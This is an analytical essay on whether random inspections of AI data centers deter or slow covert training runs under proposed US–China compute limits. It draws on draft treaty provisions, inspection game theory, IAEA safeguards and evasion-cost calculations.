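# Do random inspections slow covert AI training even when they catch nothing?

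## How inspections of AI data centers would work and why a training run can dodge them

Inspections of AI data centers are a proposed way to enforce international limits on AI training. Officials from a rival country or an international body would enter a data center and check that its operator is not training a larger system than the limits allow. In a random inspection, a lottery would determine the date or place so that the operator could not predict the visit. No such regime exists today. Researchers have outlined what one might look like, mostly for an agreement between the United States and China, since neither country is likely to accept limits without a way to check on the other.

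Inspections have a weakness because operators can pause training. An operator who learns that inspectors are coming can save the forbidden work, switch the chips to a lawful job, and resume training after the inspectors leave. It is unclear whether an inspection is worthwhile in that case.

### What a training run needs

A current AI model consists mostly of parameters, hundreds of billions of numbers or more that determine how it turns an input into an output. To set those numbers, a training program feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats with the next batch. A training run is this process from beginning to end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the term broadly to cover both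 the long initial training on general data and the later rounds that adapt a finished model. The paper contains a complete draft treaty in fifteen articles. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on AI far smarter than people.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Only specialized chips can do that much arithmetic in a useful time. Computing capacity is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, and an H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same capacity as one H100. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number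 format, would need about a week for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. The times below are scaled up from their figure. They understate how long large clusters would need, because chips lose some efficiency when thousands of them work on one job.

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
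| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips would take little more than a day, so an occasional visit would probably miss it. A run a hundred times larger would occupy the same chips for four months. Any effect random visits have on forbidden runs would therefore be mainly on the long ones.

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can predict a model's capabilities with confidence before training it, so they settle for limiting computing power as a proxy. Outsiders can check computing power because the chips are expensive, a few companies make nearly all of them, and a large installation is visible from its footprint and power draw. They judge that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000.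 They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Computation also becomes a less useful proxy for ability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so a fixed cap allows more capable systems every year. Their draft therefore also restricts research on training methods.

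### What the draft agreement would require

The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. An operator planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it beforehand, hand over the code, give access to the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs are exempt from these requirements. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times the cap on new runs.

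Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and move it to a declared site, meaning a facility that the country reports to the coalition's technical body and opens to inspection. The country would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any of the chips. The limit is 16 because, by the arithmetic above, a cheat with a cluster just under that size would need about two years to reach the training cap.

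Article VII of the draft provides for continuous verification at declared sites, rather than occasional visits. Methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators may also have to declare what their chips are computing, and the technical body can rerun some of the declared jobs to check the declarations. The chips stay off if none of these measures gives enough assurance.

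The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected sites. A government with credible information about a violation can request one, and if the coalition's Executive Council approves it by consensus, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. During the wait, officials may watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. A country has to accept no more than 20 of these inspections a year. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, so the consensus rule seems to let either of them block an inspection on its own soil. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe a related problem in arms control, where governments have tended not to invoke challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful patron. They propose letting unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection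 automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

### Scheduled, random and short-notice visits

Other agreements could rely on visits more heavily than this draft does. A scheduled visit takes place on a date the operator has known for some time, which is good enough for counting chips or servicing cameras. In a random inspection, the operator may know how often inspectors come on average, but not which day or building will be selected. "Short notice" means that little time passes between the announcement of a visit and the inspectors' access to the equipment. A random visit may or may not be short-notice, since it can come with two hours' notice or two days'. If inspectors travel openly from abroad, their travel time limits how short the notice can be. The draft suggests as a standard that teams should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an international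 airport.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes no random visits. Such visits would matter where monitoring isn't continuous, for example at military or intelligence sites, where the draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access, or in a weaker agreement whose members refuse permanent monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reviewed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They also give visits a supporting role in an AI treaty. They would put continuous monitoring first and send inspectors to follow up anomalies, respond to requests from member states or routinely visit the most important facilities.

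Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech form of inspection that could start immediately if inspectors had access. Inspectors would count the chips in a data center and install cameras so that nobody could later remove the chips unseen. Finding out what the chips have been doing is much harder. Wasil and colleagues think visits would probably reveal a forbidden training run only if the chips keep some form of activity log.

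Scher and Thiergart discuss a method they call compute accounting, in which the operator records every job and lets inspectors verify the record, partly by rerunning jobs in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This requires accurate records. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed above, and a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so an error of 4 percent could hide a run at the cap. They also warn that most of the methods they review need years of development before they can be used.

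### Where things stand at the end of 2026

None of this is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and the two governments have since done far less than it would require.

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Both governments described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The aims that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later gave for it do not include inspections. They are preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

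Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would take place or how the rules would apply. Bessent added that the two presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even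 as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two were due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

By the end of November 2026, neither government had publicly committed to caps on training, a register of chips or visits to data centers. Any claim about how random inspections would affect a cheat therefore has to rest on cost estimates and experience from other fields.

### A run can stop and start again

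Older arms control deals largely with objects. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. This made sense because a missile is large and has to leave the factory somehow, whereas a training run produces a file of numbers. Uranium centrifuges are a closer comparison, since their operator can switch them off before a visit. But an undeclared hall of centrifuges is a violation even when idle, and nobody can empty it in an afternoon. A declared cluster of AI chips is lawful whether busy or idle, and only some of the computations it could perform are forbidden. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast it with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, while the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

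A training run can also be stopped and resumed later. Developers of large models periodically save the state of a run, called a checkpoint, because some of the thousands of chips are bound to fail during training. A checkpoint contains the model's current parameters and the other data the training program needs to continue from the same place. After a breakdown, the operator loads the last checkpoint and loses only the work done since. The draft agreement relies on this, since its technical body may request checkpoints of the runs it monitors and may order a run to pause and later allow it to proceed.

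An operator with something to hide can use the same facility. Suppose a state or company (the evader) conducts a covert run, meaning a concealed training run that the agreement forbids, at a declared site without permanent monitoring. If inspectors give anything like the 24 hours' notice that the draft allows before a challenge inspection, the evader has ample time to save a checkpoint and load ordinary work. The inspectors find the right number of chips serving customers and leave, and the evader then resumes the run.

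An evader can pause a forbidden training run on the day of a visit, but a reliable log or a continuous record of power use could still reveal the work done in the weeks before. An evader might also avoid declared sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large runs would push cheats toward spreading the work over many smaller clusters. Pausing is therefore a threat mainly to agreements that rely on visits and little else. An early agreement may well fit that description, because the technical methods are not ready.

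If the run always stops in time, someone who values inspections for their chance of catching a violation, and for the deterrence that chance provides, will say the visit achieved nothing. Someone else will point to the evasion cost, which is the computing time, money and labor that evaders lose by adapting to inspections, whether or not they are caught.

Lost time would matter because it would lengthen what arms controllers call breakout time, the time a cheat needs, from the first violation, to reach the capability that the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues concede that breakout could be fast in a world that keeps its AI chips, and suggest that it might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They would still keep the chips for lawful uses and rely on verification and enforcement to stop a cheat in time. Interruptions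 from inspections would lengthen breakout far less than dismantling would. If visits stretched a covert run from four months to five, other governments would have one more month in which an informant might come forward or another inspection might arrive without enough warning for the cheat to hide it.

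## The view that inspections matter only through what they catch

Models of arms control inspections mostly leave out the time that a government loses by hiding a violation. They treat cheating as a gamble in which the government weighs what it would gain from an undetected violation against what it would lose if it were caught. Inspections affect that decision by making detection more likely. On this view, inspections do not deter a government that can always evade them.

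### The inspection game

The mathematics goes back to Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), a RAND Corporation study. Dresher asked how an inspector should spread a few inspections over a fixed span of time, or over a series of suspicious events such as tremors that might be nuclear tests. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016) describes the standard version, in which the inspectee (the party under inspection) can violate the agreement once and can count the visits as they happen. The inspector discovers the violation only by visiting in the period when it occurs.

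An example with two months and one visit shows why both sides randomize. If the inspector always came in the same month, the inspectee would violate in the other, and if the inspectee always violated in the same month, the inspector would come then. Suppose that getting caught would hurt the inspectee as much as a successful violation would benefit it. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should then visit in the first month with probability one-third, and the inspectee should violate in that month with the same probability. If the inspectee waits, it should violate in the second month only if the visit has already taken place. Under these strategies, the inspectee gets away with a violation four times in nine, is caught once in nine, and commits no violation the other four times.

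An inspector with one visit to use over two months should be less likely to visit in the first month than in the second, because an early visit leaves the second month unguarded and the inspectee knows it. This also applies to longer games. With six visits over twelve months, the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of about 41 percent rather than 50. The inspectee's expected gain is then about 18 percent of what it would be without inspections.

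The inspector does better by committing in advance to the odds of a visit. In a variant that Michael Maschler introduced in 1966, the inspector announces a random schedule and sticks to it, and the inspectee complies as long as any visits remain. After the last visit, nothing deters the inspectee from violating. This is a reason not to give an operator a fixed quota of visits. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a country that had received its 20 challenge inspections for the year would know that no more were coming.

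### The deterrence threshold

A short calculation gives the probability of discovery at which cheating stops paying. Let G be what the cheat gains from an undetected violation and L what it loses if caught, both compared with complying. Let p be the probability that inspectors discover the violation. The expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative when p exceeds G/(G + L), the deterrence threshold. The threshold is 50 percent if L equals G, 10 percent if L is nine times G, and 75 percent if L is a third of G.

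Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, get the same expression from a single-period game. In their simplest example, the inspectee gains G = 2 from an unseen violation and loses L = 1 if the inspector comes, so the inspector has to visit two-thirds of the time to make violating no better than complying. They then let a visit catch a violation in progress only with probability λ, which raises the required visit rate to G/(λ(G + L)). With λ at 80 percent, the rate in the example rises from 67 to 83 percent. If λ were below 67 percent, even a certain visit would not deter the inspectee.

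Kolokoltsov and colleagues assume that last case doesn't happen, but an evader that can pause its run before inspectors reach the equipment may well bring it about. In a few of the earlier models they survey, the violator can pay to escape capture, which would be a form of evasion cost, but their own game includes no such cost.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies the same reasoning to a pause in AI development by two rival countries. In this model, the only penalty for being caught cheating is that the other country resumes its own program. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if they race. G is therefore 0.7 and L is 1.5, which puts the threshold at about 32 percent. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide the values behind them.

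A discovery also has to come early enough for the other country to respond. In the example, a lagging country that cheats from the first day of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it started cheating two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because its computing capacity keeps growing during the pause. Monitoring would then have to find violations at about twice the original rate to deter cheating as well as before.

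Deterrence is a weaker standard than prevention. A country that cheats at Gan's threshold still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would require monitoring to find violations at six times the rate.

### How nuclear inspectors apply the same logic

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. These inspections and related checks are called safeguards. INFCIRC/153, which sets out the duties of members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states the objective of safeguards in terms that fit the formula: "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the objective in full.

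In its *Bulletin*, the IAEA sets a significant quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors have a quantity goal at each plant and also a timeliness goal, since discovering a diversion after the bomb exists would be too late. They miss the quantity goal if they leave required checks undone, even if no material is missing. So the agency judges its inspectors by whether they would have noticed a diversion. Years without a catch don't count against it, and they shouldn't count against AI inspections either. A visit that finds nothing because nobody is cheating may be effective, but only if it would have found cheating had there been any.

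The IAEA does not try to calculate a deterrence threshold. In its safeguards glossary, it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", but expects deterrence to rise with its ability to detect violations. In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA also mentions the "ignominy and sanctions" that might follow a discovery, which correspond to L.

That booklet says safeguards are valuable chiefly as evidence that a country is keeping its promises, and it treats deterrence as a subsidiary purpose. Another IAEA booklet says deterrence matters in very few cases, if any. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* describes a dispute between people who had come to regard detection and deterrence as the overriding aims and critics who thought this undervalued the promise itself. But reassurance also depends on detection, because a clean report is weak evidence of compliance if the inspectors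 would probably have missed a violation.

Nuclear inspectors often give more warning than AI inspectors could safely give. INFCIRC/153 requires at least 24 hours' notice for some visits and a week for others, and Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) quotes the clause and comments that inspections are hardly "surprising". A day's notice probably does less harm at a nuclear plant than it would at a data center. Nuclear inspectors compare the plant's stock of material with its records, so a cheat who put missing plutonium back before the visit would undo the violation. A developer who paused a covert training run before a visit would keep the progress already made.

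Safeguards researchers have also proposed choosing some inspection activities at random. The agency had limited staff to cover a growing number of plants, and random selection could keep every plant at some risk of inspection with fewer visits.

### The covert adversary in proposals for AI

Most proposals for AI verification aim to find violations. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that harmful violations would become much more likely if states could not catch cheats quickly and reliably. Weak verification deters less and gives each state a reason to cheat before the others do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into checking the declared uses of AI chips and ensuring there are no undeclared uses. They suggest that inspectors could presume a violation if a state refuses to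 cooperate, so an evader could not safely turn them away.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), verification depends on finding hidden data centers. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if it is actively concealed. Random visits to declared sites would not help find it.

Some proposals assume that the evader is a covert adversary, a term from cryptography for a cheat that breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) makes this assumption about both companies and governments. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that this helps the inspector because a covert opponent has to stay hidden every time, whereas an openly hostile one can attack a monitoring system as often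 as it likes. Inspectors can therefore check a small random sample and rely on a single discovery to defeat the cheat.

Shavit calculated how large such a sample would have to be. In his design, each chip saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and inspectors later examine chips chosen at random. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and the agreement limits training runs to about 10²⁵ FLOP. A fingerprint is incriminating only if the chip saved it after the run passed the limit, so Shavit considers a run that reaches twice the limit. If the second half took 30 days, it would occupy about 3,800 chips, and nearly all of them would save at least one fingerprint. A randomly chosen chip would have a little under a 4 percent chance of holding evidence. Inspecting about 63 chips a month would give a 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30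 days of its end.

Pausing training on the day of the visit would not defeat this design, because the fingerprints would already be on the chips. But the design needs secure logging hardware. Shavit noted in 2023 that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold lacked the necessary features, which might not be possible to add.

A single discovery defeats an evader only if other governments believe it and act on it. Cankaya notes that a mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. An evader that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear, which reduces L and raises the deterrence threshold. But an inspector who treated every bug as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree beforehand how to investigate anomalies.

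### Six visits in a year

Random visits look much weaker at a site without reliable logs. Suppose an agreement provides for six visits a year, on dates drawn independently, and an evader conducts a 26-week covert run at a declared site. Each visit has a one-half chance of falling within the run. If inspectors who visit during the run always detect it, the evader escapes only when all six visits fall outside those weeks, which has a probability of (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. The chance of discovery is therefore 98.4 percent.

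Now suppose the evader usually pauses in time, and a visit during the run detects it only 5 percent of the time. Each of the six visits then has a 2.5 percent chance of discovering the run. The chance that at least one discovers it is 1 − 0.975⁶, or 14 percent. The table shows how the result depends on what a visit can detect.

| Chance that a visit during the run detects it | Chance of discovery with six visits | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain | Visits a year for at least a 50% chance of discovery |
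|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.4% | 0.02 | 1 |
| 50% | 82% | 0.2 | 3 |
| 20% | 47% | 1.1 | 7 |
| 5% | 14% | 6.1 | 28 |
| 1% | 3% | 33 | 139 |

With a 98.4 percent chance of detection, almost any penalty would be enough to deter an evader. With a 14 percent chance, the evader would have to lose more than six times what it stood to gain, and other governments might have no penalty that large if a state expected a decisive military advantage from the run. That 14 percent is also less than half of the 32 percent in Gan's example, which would take 16 visits a year to reach.

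Spacing the visits more evenly would hardly help. With one visit at a random date in every two-month period, about three would fall within the run, and the chance of discovery would still be about 14 percent. As in the two-month game, the evader would also know after each visit that there could not be another until the next period began.

If an evader could usually pause a run in time to avoid detection, visits would lose most of their value both as a deterrent and as evidence of compliance. Suppose that other governments initially put the chance of a covert run at 10 percent. Six clean visits would lower that to 0.2 percent if a visit always detected a run in progress, but only to 8.7 percent if the evader usually paused in time.

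Someone who holds this view would try to make each visit more likely to find something. Raising each visit's chance of detecting a run from 5 to 20 percent would catch slightly more runs than increasing visits from six to 24 a year. An inspectorate with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it on activity logs, power records and shorter notice periods than on extra visits that an evader can wait out.

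## The view that inspections slow a cheat they never catch

An inspection that finds nothing may still slow a covert training run if the evader pauses the run to avoid being caught. Its chips stand idle or do lawful work while the inspectors are on site, and its engineers have to prepare for the visit and restart the run afterward.

### What an evader can lose

Evasion cost includes only what inspections add to the cost of a covert run, such as the expense of extra secrecy. It excludes the ordinary expense of secrecy, because a state training a forbidden model would hide it from foreign spies even without inspections.

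An evader at a declared site can pause the run for each visit, but it loses the computing time between stopping and getting back to full speed, plus any work done since the last checkpoint. Idle hardware also costs money, because AI chips are expensive and lose value as newer ones appear. Switching the chips to lawful jobs earns some of that money back, but the run still finishes later.

An operator who hides a training run continues it in disguise, which usually makes it less efficient because the operator has to distort the work or give some of the chips other jobs as cover. Secrecy also limits the size of the team, since every recruit is a possible informant and there are few people to recruit from. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. He also expects AI systems to do much more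 of this research within several years, which would make a small team less of a handicap.

An evader can also move the run to a site the inspectors don't know about. The declared site must still hold the chips listed in its register, so the evader needs a second set, with its own building, power and cooling. If it spreads these chips over many small sites to avoid notice, the slow connections between sites make training less efficient.

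An evader will choose whichever option delays the run least, so the delays from different options do not add up. Suppose pausing would delay a run by one month, hiding it by three and relocating it by five. The evader would pause and lose one month. Doubling the delay from hiding would change nothing, and making the delay from pausing ten times as long would raise the loss only to three months, because the evader would switch to hiding.

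Lost computing time delays training directly, but an evader with enough money and access to chips could buy extra capacity and finish on schedule. Relocation might therefore be very expensive for a rich government without slowing it much.

### Why the lottery matters

If inspectors come to a site on six days a year and the evader knows the dates, it needs to be ready only on those days. It can also schedule maintenance for them, so some of the time it loses to inspections would have been lost anyway. If the dates are drawn at random and could fall on any day, the evader has to be ready every day. Even in months when nobody comes, it must keep lawful work available to load, save checkpoints more often than breakdowns alone would justify, and have people on call who know about the run.

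The evasion cost of pausing therefore has two parts. For a run of T months with n interruptions, it is

s × T + n × c

where s is the monthly cost of staying ready and c is the cost of one interruption. More visits increase n. Unpredictable visits increase s, and they can also increase n through false alarms. If inspectors land in a country and reveal only on arrival which site the lottery has chosen, every evader there may have to pause until it knows. One visit could then interrupt several covert runs, including runs at sites the inspectors never enter.

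All this requires a short notice period. With a week's warning, an evader can train undisturbed until the announcement and has to do very little to stay ready. With two hours' warning, it may be unable to clear the equipment in time, and would have to hide the run permanently, relocate it or risk discovery.

How the inspection dates are drawn also matters more for slowing an evader than for detecting one. In the earlier example of six visits a year, drawing one random date in every two-month period hardly changed the chance of discovery. But after each visit the evader would be safe until the next period began. That would average one month in every two, so it could drop its precautions about half the time. A daily draw, with the same small chance of a visit whatever happened the day before, would leave no safe stretch.

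In principle, even a right of inspection that nobody uses could force an evader to stay ready for a visit. Scher points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice challenge inspections at any facility in a member state, with no right of refusal, and that no government has ever requested one. An evader would probably stop preparing after such a right had gone unused for years, so some inspections have to take place for the threat to remain believable.

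### Who makes the argument

The idea is older than AI. Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests argued that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that supporters of the ban stressed how hard this would be and what would happen to a state caught doing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the provisions of a verifiable treaty as ways to deter cheating, to "make cheating more complicated and more expensive", or to detect it sooner, which treats raising the cost of cheating as a separate purpose from detection.

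In writing on AI, the argument appears mostly in passing, and no school of thought has formed around it. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements by criteria that don't count delay. For declared sites, a regime succeeds only if no monitored facility violates the agreement, so one that allowed a violation but doubled the time it took would fail. Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade data center inspections, such as concealing hardware or doctoring logs, but their table doesn't include how much time or money these would take.

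Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) give the fullest statement of this view in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They asked whether a power meter outside the operator's control could reveal a training run. "Hiding is not free", they write, and they focus on whether an operator can do it with little overhead. They tested eight kinds of disguise on simulated power readings, and only one often fooled their detector. To measure how much extra computing that disguise would need, they trained a small language model, with 30 million parameters, both openly and in disguise. One form needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same quality, and another needed 267 percent more. At the lower figure, a four-month run on the same chips would take nearly eight months.

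The form of disguise that took less computing was also harder to detect. In the simulations, 13 percent of the runs that used it were still undetected after a day of monitoring. If slowing a cheat counts as success, the meter would still have achieved something in those runs, because each would have needed almost twice as much computing, even though a count of detections alone would treat them as failures.

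That is good evidence that hiding can make training much less efficient, but it is weaker evidence about random visits. A meter runs all the time, so the evader can never stop hiding, whereas someone facing occasional visits could pause for them and train normally in between. The 93 percent figure also comes from a model trained on a single chip and thousands of times smaller than the ones an agreement would be meant to stop.

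Rahman (2026) describes a different loss in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* An evader has a reason to finish early and settle for less computing, because informants, challenge inspections and financial investigations have more time to expose a long run than a short one. Rahman studied whether an evader could train a large model on many small, unregistered clusters linked by ordinary internet connections. He assumed that the run could last up to two years, which he admits may be generous to the evader. If the risk of discovery were 2.5 percent a month, for example, a two-year run would have a 46 percent chance of discovery. A six-month run on the same hardware would have a 14 percent chance, but would do only a quarter as much computing.

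Rahman doesn't think this would stop an evader. He calculates that six months would still be enough to exceed the proposed limits by a wide margin, though the model would be somewhat worse. Evaders also have a reason to go slowly, because doing the same computing in less time takes more hardware at more sites, which are easier to notice. Rahman is the only author who says that enforcement shortens covert runs, but he thinks this reason to go slowly may outweigh that effect, and he expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to choose long runs.

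Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) defends a change to that draft by pointing to the costs it imposes on evaders. The draft set the registration limit at 16 H100s, so an evader could collect many clusters just below it. The new rule also covers clusters with more high-bandwidth memory than 16 H100s have. According to the post, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters, and the evader needs five times as many clusters and far more secrecy and financial deception.

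This argument is about the cost of evading a registration rule. The same post mentions random inspections, but for their chance of finding evidence that links one small cluster to the rest of a network. According to the post, the extra cost is useful partly because a larger operation is easier to detect. Since the doubled cost is in money, it would delay only an evader that was short of funds or chips.

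Scher also argues that a covert project with a small secret data center would want to use large declared clusters for its biggest training runs. Reviewing the training on those clusters would keep the project from using its new methods on the largest concentrations of chips, though it would not reveal the secret site. Scher thinks this is valuable even though the project might never be discovered. He counts such preventive measures as "verification", but acknowledges that the word usually has a narrower meaning.

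The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* comes closest to judging verification by delay alone. Its author guesses that strict technical checks on AI servers could probably delay forbidden training by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough, but that existing prototypes of such checks would hardly slow it. These checks, too, would run more or less continuously, so the estimate can't be applied to a few visits a year.

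### A strong and a weak version

People who say that inspections slow a cheat could be making a weak or a strong claim. The weak claim is that inspections are worth having because they may detect a covert run, and worth somewhat more because they also slow it. The strong claim is that the delay alone would justify inspections, even if they never caught anyone. Neither claim implies that detection is unimportant, or that evaders would give up rather than accept the delay.

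The weak version fits easily into the deterrence calculation. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, an American report from 1989, presents a framework that includes the effect of inspections on what evasion is worth to the evader as well as on the probability of detection. A simple way to do this is to subtract the evasion cost, C, from the evader's expected payoff:

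(1 − p) × G − p × L − C

As before, p is the probability of discovery, G the gain from an undetected violation and L the loss if inspectors discover it. C is the burden of evasion, measured in the same units as G and L, and the formula assumes that the evader bears all of it whether or not inspectors discover the violation. Including C lowers the deterrence threshold for p from G/(G + L) to (G − C)/(G + L). If L equals G and evasion uses up a fifth of the gain, the threshold drops from 50 to 40 percent.

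The burden of evading inspections can matter more when detection is unlikely. In the earlier example, six visits had a 14 percent chance of discovering a run that usually paused in time, so deterring the evader required a penalty of 6.1 times what it stood to gain.

| Evasion cost, as a share of the gain | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.1 |
| 1% | 6.0 |
| 20% | 4.7 |
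| 50% | 2.5 |
| 86% | almost none |

The weak version is hard to dispute because it requires only that C be greater than zero. But if evasion reduced the gain by only one percent, the effect would hardly be worth mentioning. A government deciding how many visits to pay for would need to know which row of the table applied to its case.

The strong version is much more demanding. With no chance of discovery, the evader's payoff is G − C, so inspections would deter it only if evasion cost more than the whole gain. Otherwise the run goes ahead, and delaying it has to be worth the burden that inspections place on everyone else. Kimpson and colleagues, Rahman and MIRI all discuss evaders' costs together with the chance of detection, so they are closer to the weak version. None of them argues that random visits would be worthwhile for the delay alone. Anyone arguing that would also have to explain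 why an evader would keep pausing for visits that had no chance of exposing it.

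## Whether the cost disappears when the risk of being caught does

An evader pauses a covert run because inspectors might discover it. If inspectors had no chance of discovering the run, the evader could continue it during the visit and lose no training time. A skeptic can therefore object that evasion cost is only a side effect of the risk of detection and disappears when that risk does.

Inspections that catch nothing still slow covert training if the inspectors would recognize a forbidden run, because the evader has to pause it before they can see it. The objection holds only when the inspectors wouldn't recognize the run even if they saw it, since the evader then has no need to pause. The probability of detection is zero in both cases, so that number alone doesn't distinguish them.

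### The most an evader would pay

Let p₀ be the chance that inspectors discover a run if the evader does nothing to adapt to their visits. Let p₁ be the chance if it does adapt, at evasion cost C. An evader that doesn't adapt may still hide the run from spies and journalists, but "cheating openly" is a convenient name for what it does. With G (the gain) and L (the loss if caught) as before, the expected payoffs are

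cheating openly: G − p₀ × (G + L)

evading inspections: G − p₁ × (G + L) − C

The payoff from cheating openly is the earlier formula, rearranged. Evading is at least as good when

C ≤ (p₀ − p₁) × (G + L)

The right-hand side is what the lower risk is worth to the evader, so a rational evader never gives up more than that to get it. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico 2006) reaches the same result for companies that hide evidence from regulators. A rational violator hides evidence only if doing so saves more in expected penalties than it costs.

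Suppose that G is 10 and L is 90, which puts the deterrence threshold at 10 percent. Inspectors would discover an open run 30 percent of the time, so cheating openly is worth 10 − 30, or −20. Evasion cuts the risk to 5 percent and makes cheating worth 5 − C, where C is the evasion cost. Evasion is better than cheating openly as long as C is below 25, but complying is worth zero, so a would-be cheat complies once C exceeds 5. An evasion cost of 6 would therefore deter it, even though inspectors would catch it only 5 percent of the time. If we left out the evasion cost, we would predict that it goes ahead, because 5 percent is only half the threshold.

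Now suppose that inspections are weak, so that inspectors would discover an open run 4 percent of the time and would never discover one that uses evasion. Cheating openly is worth 10 − 4, or 6, so the evader will give up at most 4 to remove the risk. If evasion means giving up more than that, the evader trains openly and accepts the risk. The disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested nearly doubled the computing a small model needed, but it would not slow this evader at all if using it meant giving up more than 4, because the evader wouldn't use it.

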